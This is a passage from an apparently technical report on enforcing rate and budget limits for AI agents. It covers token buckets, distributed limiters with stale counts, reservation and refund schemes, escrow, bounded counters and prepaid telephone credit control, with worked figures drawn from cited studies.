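A large bucket permits a large burst even when its count is up to date. Atlassian's *Improving instance stability with rate limiting* gives the example of a developer who sends 60 requests in a single burst, using a bucket with a capacity of 60 and a refill rate of 5. An agent could do the same after a quiet period.

Operators may permit such bursts without meaning to. PyrateLimiter and Macartney's limiter both set the capacity equal to the full limit by default. Suppose an operator limits an agent to 100 file deletions an hour and keeps that default. If the agent malfunctions when the bucket is full and a person needs 10 minutes to notice and stop it, the agent can delete up to 116 files. With a capacity of 1 and the same refill rate, it can delete at most 17.

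A small bucket slows legitimate work, which often comes in bursts. An agent that needs to read 30 files at the start of a task would have to wait for most of them. Similarly, Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second and refuse short bursts. Separate buckets for different actions reduce these delays. An operator could give an agent a large bucket for reading files and one with a capacity of 1 for deleting them.

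A bucket with a small capacity also needs an up-to-date count to keep bursts small. If the agent can delete 200 files a second and the count is 0.1 seconds old, about 20 extra deletions get through, so a bucket with a capacity of 1 permits a burst of about 21.

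## What happens when many checkpoints share one limit?

The previous section described a stale count at a single checkpoint. A large service usually has many checkpoints, such as a gateway in each region, and a customer's agents may send requests through any of them. Each checkpoint can count its own traffic immediately, but it can count traffic elsewhere only when reports of it arrive. Agents can therefore exceed a shared limit even when every checkpoint correctly applies the limit to the use it has counted.

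Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues (2007), in *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, give the example of a provider with ten data centres that wants to limit one service's total traffic to 100 megabits per second (Mbps). If each centre allows the full 100 Mbps, the service can reach 1,000 Mbps by using all ten at once. If each centre allows a tenth, the total cannot exceed 100 Mbps, but a service whose traffic all goes through one centre gets only 10 Mbps.

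A fixed split wastes capacity whenever demand is uneven. Raghavan and colleagues ran web servers at ten sites across North America under a shared limit of 5 Mbps, then moved all the demand to four of them. Under a fixed split, those four sites could use only 2 Mbps between them. If 20 agents split a $500 budget evenly, an agent whose task costs $30 has to stop at $25, even if the other 19 have spent nothing.

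### One central counter

A central counter avoids both problems. Every checkpoint queries it before allowing a request, and the counter checks the limit and deducts the request in a single step. The drawback is that every request has to wait for the counter's response.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues the certificates browsers use to verify websites, built its first rate limiter on a shared database in 2015. *Scaling Our Rate Limits to Prepare for a Billion Active Certificates* (Frank, 2025) reports that as the service grew, the limiter strained the database servers and slowed every request. Databricks had a similar problem. Each of its checks needed two trips across the network, and in one cloud the slowest 1% of trips took more than 10 to 20 milliseconds, according to ByteByteGo. All the counts also sat in one database, so a single failure could disable the limiter.

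Gloo Gateway, a program that routes traffic to a company's services, by default lets requests through if the central server does not answer within 100 milliseconds, according to its manual, *Server Config (Enterprise)*. Unkey, which provides rate limiting to software developers, switches its checkpoints to local counts after repeated failures. This is safer than having no limit, but ten checkpoints that cannot see each other's counts could together allow ten times the limit.

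The delay from a central counter matters less for AI agents than for web traffic. If a model call lasts 30 seconds, a 20-millisecond check adds less than 0.1% to that time. Twenty agents that each make one call every 30 seconds need less than one check a second, which any database can handle. An operator with a small group of agents therefore has little reason to give up an exact count for speed, though a provider that handles millions of requests a second has more.

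### How much a stale shared count lets through

Checkpoints can decide locally and update the central counter at intervals instead of asking it about every request. API7's *Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances* describes a commercial gateway that works this way. Each instance sends its recent count to a shared database and gets back the number of requests that remain. Until the next update, it subtracts only the requests it has admitted itself from that number.

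Suppose two gateways each receive 400 requests a second and update every 0.2 seconds. At the last update, 80 requests remained. Each gateway admits 80 before the next update, for a total of 160, so the overshoot is 80. For N gateways that each receive r requests per second and update every s seconds, API7 puts the overshoot at about:

(N − 1) × r × s

This formula is the earlier product of peak rate and delay, except that each gateway already counts its own traffic. It is an estimate because gateways update at different times. Almost one interval may pass before a gateway reports a request, and almost another before a different gateway reads the new total. An operator who needs a firm maximum should allow for two intervals and use the peak rate for r.

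API7 tested two gateways with the traffic in this example. It compared a fixed window with a sliding window, which counts part of the previous period's use against the current one.

| Limit | Admitted with a fixed window | Admitted with a sliding window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 per second | about 579 per second (+16%) | about 445 per second (−10%) |
| 1,000 per 10 seconds | 1,085 to 1,087 in every window (+8.5%) | 1,082 in the first window, +0.2% over the whole run |

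The fixed windows let through 79 to 87 extra requests each time, close to the predicted 80. The excess depends on traffic and delay, not on the limit, so it is a smaller percentage of the larger limit. A fixed window repeats the excess after every reset, while a sliding window makes up for it by admitting fewer requests later. On the one-second limit, the sliding window admitted too few requests because the gateways kept counting expired ones until their next update. API7 recommends an update interval of no more than about 5% of the window.

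The worst case is much larger, at N times the limit. Every gateway starts a new window with the full limit, so if a large enough burst reaches all of them before their first update, each can admit the full amount. API7 therefore advises customers to build servers that can handle N times the limit, whichever type of window they use.

An update interval this short adds little to overspending by agents. The 20 agents in the earlier example can spend $60 a minute, or $1 a second, so two intervals of 0.2 seconds would add at most $0.40 to the overshoot, apart from unfinished calls. Stale counts between gateways matter more for actions that are fast and cost little but can be harmful, such as deleting files or sending emails.

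### Why Databricks accepts a small excess

Databricks had a stronger reason to avoid waiting for a counter, because its services handle millions of requests a second. In September 2025, Databricks' Suyog Soti published an account of its new rate limiter, which ByteByteGo has summarised. The programs that send requests now allow them by default instead of checking each one with the rate-limit service. They count the requests and report the totals to the service about every 100 milliseconds. The service returns a list of customers to limit, with the fraction of each customer's requests to refuse and the time to stop refusing them.

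A customer can exceed its limit between reports. If the limit is 1,000 requests a second and the customer sends 2,000 a second, it reaches the limit in half a second. In the next 100 milliseconds it can send another 200 requests, an excess of 20%. Databricks wanted to keep the excess to about 5%, so it needed more than frequent reports.

Its engineers first had the service predict demand from the previous second. The service told senders to refuse this fraction of requests:

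(estimated demand − limit) / estimated demand

With demand of 2,000 and a limit of 1,000, senders would refuse half. This works if demand in the next second is similar to demand in the last, so Databricks added a local limiter in each sender to catch large spikes. It later replaced the predictions with token buckets whose balances can go negative, so that any excess counts against later requests, as the previous section described.

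The engineers considered three other designs. Senders could fetch a block of permits in advance, a form of lease, but this led to awkward cases when a sender started up or when its permits expired or ran out. Holding requests to check them in batches would have added delay and used more memory. Checking only a sample of requests would have worked poorly for small limits, where a few unchecked requests make a large difference.

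Databricks accepted the excess to make its slowest rate-limit checks about ten times faster. The load on the rate-limit service also became predictable, because reports arrive at a fixed pace even when traffic comes in bursts. This is a good trade for servers that can absorb the excess, but for language model tokens, Databricks instead reserves each request's maximum output in advance.

The new design still depends on knowing which server holds a customer's count. Databricks spreads the counts over many servers with a program called Dicer, which assigns each customer to a server and moves customers when a server fails or becomes overloaded. Adya, Meek and colleagues explain in *Open Sourcing Dicer* that servers may learn of a new assignment at different times, because Databricks chose quick recovery over strict ownership. Two servers could therefore briefly keep separate counts for the same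 customer. This does little damage when a limit lasts one second, but a month-long budget would need a more durable record.

### Sharing a rate among hundreds of sites

Raghavan and colleagues wanted a group of separate limiters to behave like a single token bucket. In their designs, each limiter measures its own demand and sends the figure at short intervals to a few randomly chosen others. Each then estimates total demand from the figures it receives.

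Their most direct design was a "global token bucket". Each limiter has a bucket of permits that refills at the full shared rate. The limiter removes permits for its own traffic and for the other limiters' traffic, using the rate they last reported. If traffic elsewhere has since slowed, the bucket keeps draining at the old rate and the limiter refuses traffic that should pass. If traffic elsewhere has sped up, the bucket drains too slowly.

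The researchers tested this design with two limiters sharing a limit of 10 Mbps. Three connections went through one limiter and seven through the other, so the traffic should have split about 3 to 7. Over each second the total stayed close to 10 Mbps, but the limiter with seven connections took almost all of it. Stale information had harmed fairness more than it had harmed the total. The design performed well only with very frequent reports and no smoothing of the figures, and the researchers abandoned it.

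The second design, "global random drop", discards a fraction of the traffic at every limiter. The fraction comes from the same formula Databricks later used. If total demand is 12.5 Mbps and the limit is 10 Mbps, each limiter drops 20% of its packets. Each limiter needs an estimate of total demand, but doesn't need to know when packets arrived at the others. The design worked well when the limiters updated their estimates every 50 milliseconds. With updates every 500 milliseconds it dropped packets erratically, and with more than 50 limiters it failed to hold the total to the limit, even when the limiters sent more messages.

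The most successful design, "flow proportional share", gives each limiter its own token bucket and a share of the total rate in proportion to the number of connections it serves. If one limiter has three connections and another has seven, they get 3 and 7 Mbps of a 10 Mbps limit. A connection slowed by something else counts for less, so one running at half the normal speed counts as half a connection. The number of connections changes more slowly than the traffic they carry, so a slightly old count is usually still about right.

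Raghavan and colleagues tested this design with up to 490 limiters, a shared limit of 50 Mbps and a network that sometimes lost reports. With 490 limiters, 1,249 connections passed through the system, and their total traffic stayed close to the limit. The limiters' messages used more bandwidth than the paper's estimate of under 3% of the limit, which appears to confuse bytes with bits. The paper's introduction gives a rate of 23 kilobits per second for each limiter, so 490 limiters would send about 11 Mbps, more than a fifth of the limit.

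The method may also work less well for AI agents than for internet connections. Most connections slow down when packets go missing and settle at similar speeds, so their number is a good measure of demand. Agents can differ greatly in how many calls they make, and an agent may retry a refused call immediately. An operator could still divide a limit according to the number of agents at each checkpoint, but the shares would match demand less closely.

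None of the three designs can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly responsive, a tradeoff that Raghavan and colleagues consider unavoidable for any distributed limiter. Suppose one site is using the whole limit when traffic suddenly arrives at another. If the second site admits the traffic immediately, the total exceeds the limit. If it waits until the first site has slowed down, it refuses traffic that a single shared bucket might have admitted. The wait lasts at least as long as a message takes to travel between the sites.

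A broken network makes that wait indefinite. Limiters that lose contact may each treat the others as idle, and N of them could then admit N times the limit. Raghavan and colleagues suggest a middle course between failing open and failing closed, in which each limiter lowers its own limit by 1/N of the shared limit for every limiter it can no longer reach. If all of them lose contact, each keeps a fixed 1/N share, which wastes capacity but keeps the total within the limit.

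### Fifty devices spending 36 budgets

The gateways in these examples exchange information several times a second. Sarkar (2026) simulated much longer gaps between updates in *When Privacy Moves ML-Mediated Decisions On Device*. In the simulation, 50 users' devices choose which advertisements to show, so that private data does not have to leave them. Each of 36 advertising campaigns has a budget that any device can spend. A central service periodically sends every device the amount each campaign has spent. Until the next update, a device adds only its own purchases to that figure.

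The simulation divides a day into 100 ticks of 14.4 minutes. Each tick has about 3,000 chances to show an ad, of which about 310 suit at least one campaign. In the main experiment, Sarkar set the budgets at a twentieth of what the campaigns would have spent without limits. Each setting ran on the same 30 random sequences of demand, so differences between the results come from the lag, not chance. Overspend is the sum of every campaign's excess divided by the sum of all budgets, so one campaign's unspent money does not offset another's excess.

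| Time between updates | Mean overspend | Sarkar's upper bound on the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5% | not reported |
| 1 tick (14.4 minutes) | 18% | 70% |
| 2 ticks (28.8 minutes) | 50% | 146% |
| 5 ticks (1.2 hours) | 190% | 360% |
| 10 ticks (2.4 hours) | 479% | 717% |
| 25 ticks (6 hours) | 1,346% | 1,789% |
| 50 ticks (12 hours) | 1,669% | 2,358% |

With updates twice a day, the limits had little effect. Without limits, the campaigns would have spent about 20 times their budgets, so at that rate a budget lasts about a twentieth of a day, or five ticks. A campaign could run out and keep spending for hours before an update reached any device.

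Larger budgets reduced the overspend but did not eliminate it. When Sarkar set the budgets at half of what spending would be without a limit, instead of a twentieth, the mean overspend with a 50-tick lag was still 107%. Uneven demand increased the overspend at short lags. When traffic came in bursts and some devices were busier than others, the overspend with a one-tick lag rose from 18% to 40%.

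The number of devices affected overspend less than the amount of traffic did. With the same total traffic, overspend at one tick was about 13% with 10 devices, 18% with 50 and 20% with 200. The increase is small because even with 10 devices, each one lacks data on about nine-tenths of recent spending. Doubling the traffic raised overspend at one tick from 18% to 47%, and halving it brought overspend close to zero.

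Sarkar also tried a stricter check, in which a device rejects any purchase larger than the remaining budget it can see. This eliminated the overspend when there was no lag, but 12% remained with a lag of one tick. Each device stayed within the budget it could see, and the excess came from purchases that other devices had not yet reported.

The percentages are not reliable estimates for real budgets, because Sarkar measured spending in abstract units instead of money, used artificial campaigns and did not model network failures or deliberate timing. The simulated bidders also report their values honestly, although the paper separately shows that the auction's payment rule rewards misreporting. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it held at every level of demand once the lag was long.

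### Sarkar's bound on the average overspend

Sarkar proved that the average excess cannot be larger than a certain amount. The proof treats each category of advertising separately and then adds the categories up. For one category, the theorem states:

average excess ≤ p × E[K + A × min(KΔ, R)]

Here p is the highest possible charge for one ad, A is the average number of opportunities per tick, and Δ is the number of ticks between updates. K is the number of campaigns that run out of budget, and R is the time left in the day after the first one runs out. E is the average over all possible days.

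Each of the K campaigns can exceed its budget on the purchase that uses up its remaining money, which accounts for the first K. After that, devices may keep buying ads for the campaign until the next update, at most Δ ticks later. Even if exhausted campaigns win every opportunity during those periods at the highest price, they add at most p × A × KΔ on average. The periods cannot last beyond the end of the day, so R is another maximum.

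For example, suppose a category has 25 opportunities per tick, the highest charge is 100 units, and one campaign runs out early in the day. With a lag of two ticks, the average excess is at most 100 × (1 + 25 × 2) = 5,100 units.

The theorem has the same form as the earlier bound, peak rate times delay plus in-flight work, but it uses the average number of opportunities because they arrive at random. It therefore limits the average excess over many days, and the excess on a single day could be higher. It also requires a maximum charge and budgets fixed in advance. In the simulation, the bound was about four times the measured overspend at one tick and 1.4 times at 50 ticks. The bound is loose partly because it doesn't use the information each device has about its own purchases.

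### Why better pacing cannot replace missing information

All the runs in the table used a basic feedback controller for pacing, which slows a campaign's spending so that its budget lasts all day. Sarkar compared this controller with one that also corrects for accumulated past errors. The second controller reduced overspend from 18% to 7% at a lag of one tick, but only from 50% to 47% at two ticks. At lags of five ticks or more, the two controllers produced identical results.

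Neither controller can respond to purchases that haven't been reported to it. Suppose the last update showed $100 left, and ten devices have received no updates since. Each device has to behave the same way whether the other nine have spent nothing or $90. Together they can overspend unless the amounts they are each allowed to spend add up to $100 or less. With that restriction, one device may run out while another holds money it does not need.

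Better demand forecasts can make overspending rarer and help divide the money more sensibly, but they cannot remove this choice. The remaining options are to send updates more often or to reserve part of the budget for each device. Sarkar notes that reservations would eliminate overspending but would leave money with devices that see little demand.

### How few messages can detect a crossing

Updating more often does not require reporting every action. Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi (2008), in *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring*, calculated how much communication a group needs to detect that its total has crossed a threshold. In their method, members send few reports when the total is far below the threshold and more as it gets closer. Yi, in *Tracking Distributed Data*, explains the method as a countdown in rounds.

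Suppose ten checkpoints share a limit of 10,240 actions. In the first round, each checkpoint sends a signal to the coordinator, the program that keeps the total, after every 512 actions it counts. The round ends after ten signals, when at least 5,120 actions have taken place. Each checkpoint then has fewer than 512 unreported actions, so the total must still be below 10,240. The coordinator sends the checkpoints a message to start the next round, in which they signal every 256 actions.

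| Round | Actions per signal | Total known at the end of the round | Messages so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 512 | 5,120 | 20 |
| 2 | 256 | 7,680 | 40 |
| 3 | 128 | 8,960 | 60 |
| 4 | 64 | 9,600 | 80 |
| 5 | 32 | 9,920 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,230 | 200 |

Each round takes ten signals and ten replies, and halves the distance to the limit. If the operator is willing to stop the agents at about 97% of the limit, five rounds and 100 messages are enough. Continuing to the exact limit takes about 200 messages, compared with 10,240 if the checkpoints reported every action. The method also avoids the waste of a fixed split, since a busy checkpoint can send several of the ten signals in a round while an idle one sends none.

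For k checkpoints and a permitted error of ε (5%, for example), the communication grows in proportion to k × log(1/ε). Cormode and colleagues also proved that any method without randomness needs communication at least on the order of k × log(1/(εk)). When ε is much smaller than 1/k, the two expressions are close, so no such method can do much better. An exact count for a threshold of τ actions needs communication in proportion to k × log τ.

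With randomness, the number of messages no longer has to depend on the number of checkpoints. In another of their methods, a checkpoint counts a certain number of actions and then sends a signal with probability 1/k. The coordinator raises the alarm after a number of signals set only by the permitted error. For a permitted error of 5%, the constants in their proof give about 37,000 signals, so the method would use fewer messages than the countdown only when several thousand checkpoints share the limit. It can also give a wrong answer up to a third of the time unless the operator runs several copies.

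These results concern the amount of communication and assume that messages arrive instantly. With real delays, agents can keep acting while a signal or a stop is on its way, so the operator still needs a safety margin for the delay. The countdown shows that a fixed reporting interval is often wasteful. Reports every 100 milliseconds achieve little when a group has used a tenth of its budget, and may be too slow when it has used 99%.

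Randomised counting has a further weakness if agents can see the running total. Cohen, Shechner and Stemmer (2025), in *A Simple and Robust Protocol for Distributed Counting*, studied a known method in which each checkpoint reports its count at random moments. The coordinator adds an allowance to each reported count for the events that the checkpoint would typically have counted since its last report. An attacker can send requests through one checkpoint until the total changes, which shows that the checkpoint has just reported, and then move on to the next. The coordinator still adds the allowance for each checkpoint the attacker has left, even though no events have occurred there since its last report, so the total becomes too high.

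Against a resource limit, this attack would stop agents too early instead of letting them overspend, so an attacker could use it to shut out others who share the limit. Cohen and colleagues fix the flaw by having each event trigger an identical signal with the same probability at every checkpoint. The attacker then gains nothing by moving between checkpoints, and the new method needs at most a constant factor more communication than the old one. The countdown is not vulnerable to such attacks because it uses no randomness, and its guarantee holds for every possible sequence of requests.

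## Can a limit be made exact by reserving before acting?

A checkpoint can keep agents within a limit by deducting the maximum cost of each action before allowing it. Late reports then cause no overshoot, because the checkpoint has already counted every action the agents have started. But the maximum cost of a model call is hard to know, and reserving money for costs that rarely occur leaves part of the limit unused.

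### The race between checking and spending

Checking a spending limit without reserving money for the call can fail when agents run in parallel. In *Token Budgets*, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan reproduced this failure with three agents sharing a limit of 60 units, each unit worth a thousandth of a cent. Before calling a model, each agent checked whether recorded spending left room for the call's estimated cost of 31 units. It recorded the actual cost, 23 units, only after the call. While the first agent waited for its answer, the other two made the same check and also found no recorded spending. All three calls went ahead and cost 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 trials.

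Programmers call this a check-then-act race. The same code is safe if the agents run one after another, because the first two calls leave only 14 units and the third agent fails its check. It is also safe in parallel if the limit is 69 or more, so a test with a high limit would not reveal the fault.

Khan also ran four disciplined versions, and none overshot in 30 trials.

| Version | Limit | Calls allowed per trial | Average spending |
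| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check first, record afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| Shared budget with a lock, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Shared budget with a lock, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Budget split three ways, in Rust | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Budget split three ways, in Rust | 100 | 3 | 69 |

A lock lets only one agent at a time check the budget and deduct from it. The program releases the lock before the model call begins, so calls can still overlap. Under a limit of 60 units, only one reservation of 31 fits at a time. The first call used only 23 units, which left 37, enough to reserve a second call, but the program had already rejected the other agents' requests. A program that made them wait would have completed two calls.

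The split versions gave each agent a third of the budget. With a limit of 60, each agent got 20 units, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so no agent could start. Only the version with a limit of 100 completed all three calls. The other three stayed within 60 by doing less work, and the locked Rust version also had a shorter prompt, which used 1 unit.

The programming language made no difference to the overshoot. Khan chose Rust because its compiler can reject a program in which two agents hold the same budget, which protects against a programmer forgetting the lock.

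### Reserve, act, settle, refund

A reservation system handles each action in four steps. It reserves the action's maximum cost, lets the action run, settles the actual cost and refunds the difference. Syed and Silaghi (2026), in *Pollard*, a design for software that controls and records agents' actions, give the rule for the first step. The system admits an action only if:

settled use + active reservations + new reservation ≤ limit

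It has to make this check and record the new reservation as a single indivisible step, or the race returns. Suppose three agents share a limit of $1.00 and each call can cost up to $0.40:

| Event | Settled | Reserved | Free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A reserves $0.40 | $0.00 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Agent B reserves $0.40 | $0.00 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Agent C asks for $0.40 and has to wait | $0.00 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
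| A's call ends at $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.40 | $0.45 |
| C reserves $0.40 | $0.15 | $0.80 | $0.05 |
| B's call ends at $0.30 | $0.45 | $0.40 | $0.15 |
| C's call ends at $0.20 | $0.65 | $0.00 | $0.35 |

The free amount can never become negative, because a new reservation has to fit within it and settlement replaces a reservation with a cost that is no larger. Settled use therefore never exceeds the limit. Syed and Silaghi show that if some calls cost more than the system reserved for them, use exceeds the limit by at most the sum of those excesses.

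In the first section's example, ten agents with $0.10 left in their budget started twenty calls at $0.30 each and overshot by $5.90. A reservation system would have refused all twenty and left the $0.10 unspent.

Syed and Silaghi tested their rule on groups of workers sharing a PostgreSQL database, introducing delays, lost messages and database restarts. None of the 122 groups exceeded an exact limit. That count covers only workers that kept their reservations until settlement, so it shows that the program follows the rule but doesn't measure how often the rule's conditions hold in practice. The rule also can't limit calls an agent makes outside the system, and the system must stop admitting work whenever the shared database is unavailable.

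### Reservation against five common set-ups

Khan compared reservation with five common ways of limiting an agent, using a task that makes the agent retry repeatedly. With a limit of $0.02, all five overshot in 30 of 30 runs, and reservation never did.

Three of the five were the step limits in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. These count rounds instead of money, and Khan included them because operators use them as substitutes for a cost limit. Their overshoots show that step limits fail as substitutes, but are little evidence about how well cost checks work. The other two, a cost monitor attached to LangGraph and the LiteLLM gateway, track money. They check after each call, so they can't stop the call that crosses the limit.

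The 30 runs are far from independent because Khan set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero, making repeated runs nearly identical. Khan cautions that each set-up amounts to about one observation, and so relies more on 160 runs at four temperatures between 0 and 1. In those runs, reservation produced no overshoots and no unnecessary refusals.

A simple Python counter using the same cost estimates also kept a single agent within its limit in every run. A Python simulation with cruder estimates reserved too little and so overspent with two of three model providers. The accuracy of the estimate therefore matters more than the software that enforces the limit.

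A reservation system can also avoid overshoot by refusing every call. In one test, the estimated cost of a single call was about six times the limit, so the system refused all 30 runs before making any calls. An operator who sets a very low limit should expect this result.

### What a safe estimate costs

The maximum cost of a model call is the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the most output tokens the model may write times the output price. The operator can set the maximum output by capping the length of the answer. To estimate the input tokens, Khan's default method uses the length of the request in bytes for some providers, which overstates the count because most tokens are several bytes long. For Anthropic's models, it doubles a separate estimate that had been too low by a factor of up to 1.88 on complicated tool descriptions.

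This caution explains the reservations of four to six times actual cost mentioned earlier. Khan reports the following figures from 5,190 calls and three ways of estimating:

| Method | Reservation divided by actual cost | Added time per call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default estimate | mean 6.20, median 2.51 | negligible |
| Adaptive estimate | median 2.11 | negligible |
| Count with the model's own tokenizer | about 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.94 to 1.75 seconds |

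The default's mean is much higher than its median because a minority of calls reserve far more than the rest. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, gives nearly exact estimates but takes about 1 to 1.7 seconds, which adds 3 to 6% to a 30-second model call. Even an exact count of the prompt can't be used to predict exactly how long the answer will be, so reservations are likely to be larger where answers vary a lot in length.

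Large reservations mainly reduce how many calls can run at once. Suppose agents share $10, and each call costs $0.10 but reserves $0.60. At most 16 calls can run together, although $10 would pay for 100. If agents wait for refunds, they can still spend almost all of the $10, because the system refuses a new call only when less than $0.60 is free.

In Khan's test in Rig, a framework for building agents in Rust, reserving money before each call left part of the budget unspent. An agent had 40 tasks and a limit of $0.05. The system allowed 22 calls, refused 18 and finished at $0.0404. Each call cost about $0.0018 on average, but the system reserved 5.64 times as much, or about $0.0104. It therefore could not allow another call with the remaining $0.0096, which would have covered five more at the average cost.

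When four agents shared one limit, they spent a total of $0.0400 and completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Reservation kept the total within the limit but did not divide it fairly, because the system served whichever agent asked first.

Reserving more than is needed costs more if the money has to be in an account beforehand. Khan estimates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 each would have to commit $3,000 a day in reservations to cover $500 of use.

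Providers reserve capacity too. In an example from Databricks' *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas*, a request caps its answer at 500 tokens. Databricks sets aside 500 tokens of the customer's rate limit, the model writes 350, and Databricks immediately credits back the unused 150. If the customer sets no cap, Databricks reserves a default amount and corrects it afterwards, so an unusually long answer can use more than the reservation.

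A cap on response length matters because some models can write very long answers. Kimi K3, an open model that Databricks hosts, can produce up to 1,048,576 tokens in one response, but Databricks's standard limit is 40,000 output tokens a minute. A request that reserved the full length would exceed that limit by itself. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, ten requests fit into a minute's allowance, but any answer that needs more than 4,000 tokens is cut off.

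### When a call costs more than its reservation

Hidden reasoning makes the estimate unreliable, because the customer pays for it but a cap on answer length does not limit it. According to *Token Budgets*, there can be 5 to 50 times as many hidden tokens as visible ones.

Suppose a call's output is limited to 1,000 visible tokens at $15 per million, so the system reserves $0.015 for it. If the model also generates 20,000 hidden tokens, the output costs $0.315, or 21 times the reservation. The proof no longer applies, because it assumes that no call costs more than its reservation.

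The provider can fix this by enforcing a cap on reasoning tokens. At the same price, a cap of 1,024 tokens adds about $0.015 to each reservation and makes the maximum cost known again. The maximum is also known if the provider's output cap includes reasoning, so an operator needs to check what each cap covers. Without a tight cap, the operator has to reserve for the worst case. Khan saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on tasks with extended reasoning.

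Refunds introduce another weakness, because the system relies on the provider's report of what a call used. If the report is too low, the system refunds money that the agent has already spent. Khan simulated this with 1,000 sessions for each level of under-reporting:

| Reported share of actual use | Sessions over the limit | Average excess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 666 | 13.9% |
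| A fifth | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 354.4% |

When the provider reported a fifth of actual use, comparing the records with the provider's bill after every third call reduced the number of sessions over the limit to 593 and the average excess to 22.9%. An operator could also choose never to refund the unused part of a reservation. Total reservations would then stay within the limit, but if they are four to six times the actual cost, agents could use only about a sixth to a quarter of the budget.

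*Agent libOS* refunds the whole reservation if the call certainly never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum.

### Handing part of a budget to another agent

An agent that delegates work also needs to give its helpers a budget. In the Agent Contracts framework, Ye and Tan require that these budgets add up to no more than the agent's own. They suggest that the agent reserve 10 to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs, and divide the rest equally, by the expected difficulty of each task, or by negotiation. When a helper finishes, its unused budget returns to a shared pool.

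If 20 helpers share $500 and the parent holds back 10%, each helper receives $22.50. If five of them finish after spending $12.50 each, they return $50 in total. Added to the $50 held back, that leaves the parent $100 to give to helpers with harder tasks.

A helper can still overspend its share, like the agent mentioned earlier that used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. Ye and Tan acknowledge that a contract can't stop a single expensive call from exceeding the budget, because its token use is unknown until it ends. The money kept back can cover such overruns if the parent has not already handed it out. In the example, the $50 kept back covers an overrun of $2.50 by every helper.

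Checking the estimated cost before each call closes this gap to the extent that the estimates are accurate. When Khan ran Agent Contracts with such a check and a limit of $0.02, it admitted one call, refused the second and stayed within the limit. Khan's own system did the same.

Limits on the number of actions are simpler to delegate because they need no estimate. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes permissions made of numbered slots, each good for one action. An agent must claim a slot before acting, and if several agents claim the same slot at once, at most one succeeds. An agent that creates a helper gives up or sets aside some of its own slots, so the two cannot both use the same slot.

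Limiting what each task can spend does not limit the total across tasks. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that reservation keeps one task within its budget however many subagents and retries it involves, but notes that the proof does not cover several tasks together. Ten tasks with budgets of $500 each can spend $5,000. The paper proposes reserving each task's budget from a larger one belonging to the person or company responsible for all of them.

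### Escrow and bounded counters

Reservation is much older than AI agents. *The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) describes it for databases in which one operation might take a long time, perhaps because it waits for a person. The method sets a quantity aside "in escrow" for the operation and leaves the rest available, whereas locking the record would block everyone else until the operation finished. When the operation ends, the database takes back whatever was not used, or everything if the operation failed. O'Neil compares this to an advance on travel expenses.

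The database tracks the lowest value that the record could reach if every pending operation used all it had set aside. In one of O'Neil's examples, a warehouse has 100 items and the first operation sets aside 50. A second operation requests 50 more on condition that at least 20 remain, but the database rejects this because the stock could fall to zero. It accepts a request for 20 on condition that at least 30 remain. It then rejects a request from the first operation for another 20, because granting it could break that condition.

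These refusals sometimes turn out to have been unnecessary. If the second operation later fails and returns its 20 items, the first could have used them. An agent may also wait unnecessarily because another agent reserved more of the budget than it needed.

O'Neil's method still uses one record for each quantity. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea to several sites with a "bounded counter". If a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10, the sites share 30 rights, each allowing a reduction of one. Three sites might receive 10 rights each. A site can use its own rights without contacting any other site, and the counter cannot fall below 10 however the rights are used.

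Stale information is harmless in this design. The rights a site holds are:

initial rights + rights received − rights sent − rights used

A site's record of the rights it has sent and used is always current, because only that site can send or use its rights. Its record may not yet include rights sent to it by another site, so it may refuse spending that it has the rights to cover, but it will never approve spending beyond them. The gateways in the previous section overshot because each relied on old figures for the others' spending, which a site with its own rights does not need.

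Sites can move rights to where demand is. A site that runs low requests half the difference between its holdings and another site's, and no site gives away more than half of what it has per request. If one gateway has $4 of a shared budget left and another has $40, the first requests $18 and both end up with $22.

Balegas and colleagues tested bounded counters in three Amazon data centres, two in the United States and one in Europe, with round trips of roughly 80 to 160 milliseconds between them. They set a counter to 6,000 and let programs at all three sites reduce it. When the programs read the counter and then reduced it, they went past the limit, and the excess grew with the number of programs. The bounded counter never went past the limit. Most operations were fast because they were local, but a few had to wait for rights from another site, and this happened more often as the counter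 neared its limit.

If the connection between sites fails, each site can continue to spend its own rights but cannot send any to the others. If a whole site fails, its rights are unavailable until it recovers. Both failures leave part of the limit unused, but neither lets the sites exceed it.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. It explains that sites that cannot communicate have to divide the money in advance, because once one site spends a dollar, no other site can spend it.

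### Prepaid telephone charging

Telephone companies use the same method for prepaid customers. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), an internet standard, defines credit control in four steps: checking whether credit is available, reserving it, deducting the cost when the service ends, and refunding what the customer didn't use.

Before a call begins, the network equipment requests permission from a credit server. The server works out the price, reserves money from the customer's balance and grants a number of minutes, megabytes or other units. The equipment counts the units as the customer uses them, and when they run out, it reports the use and requests more. At the end of the call it sends a final report, and the server returns any unused money to the balance. Each grant is a lease, a portion of the balance that the equipment can spend without another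 request.

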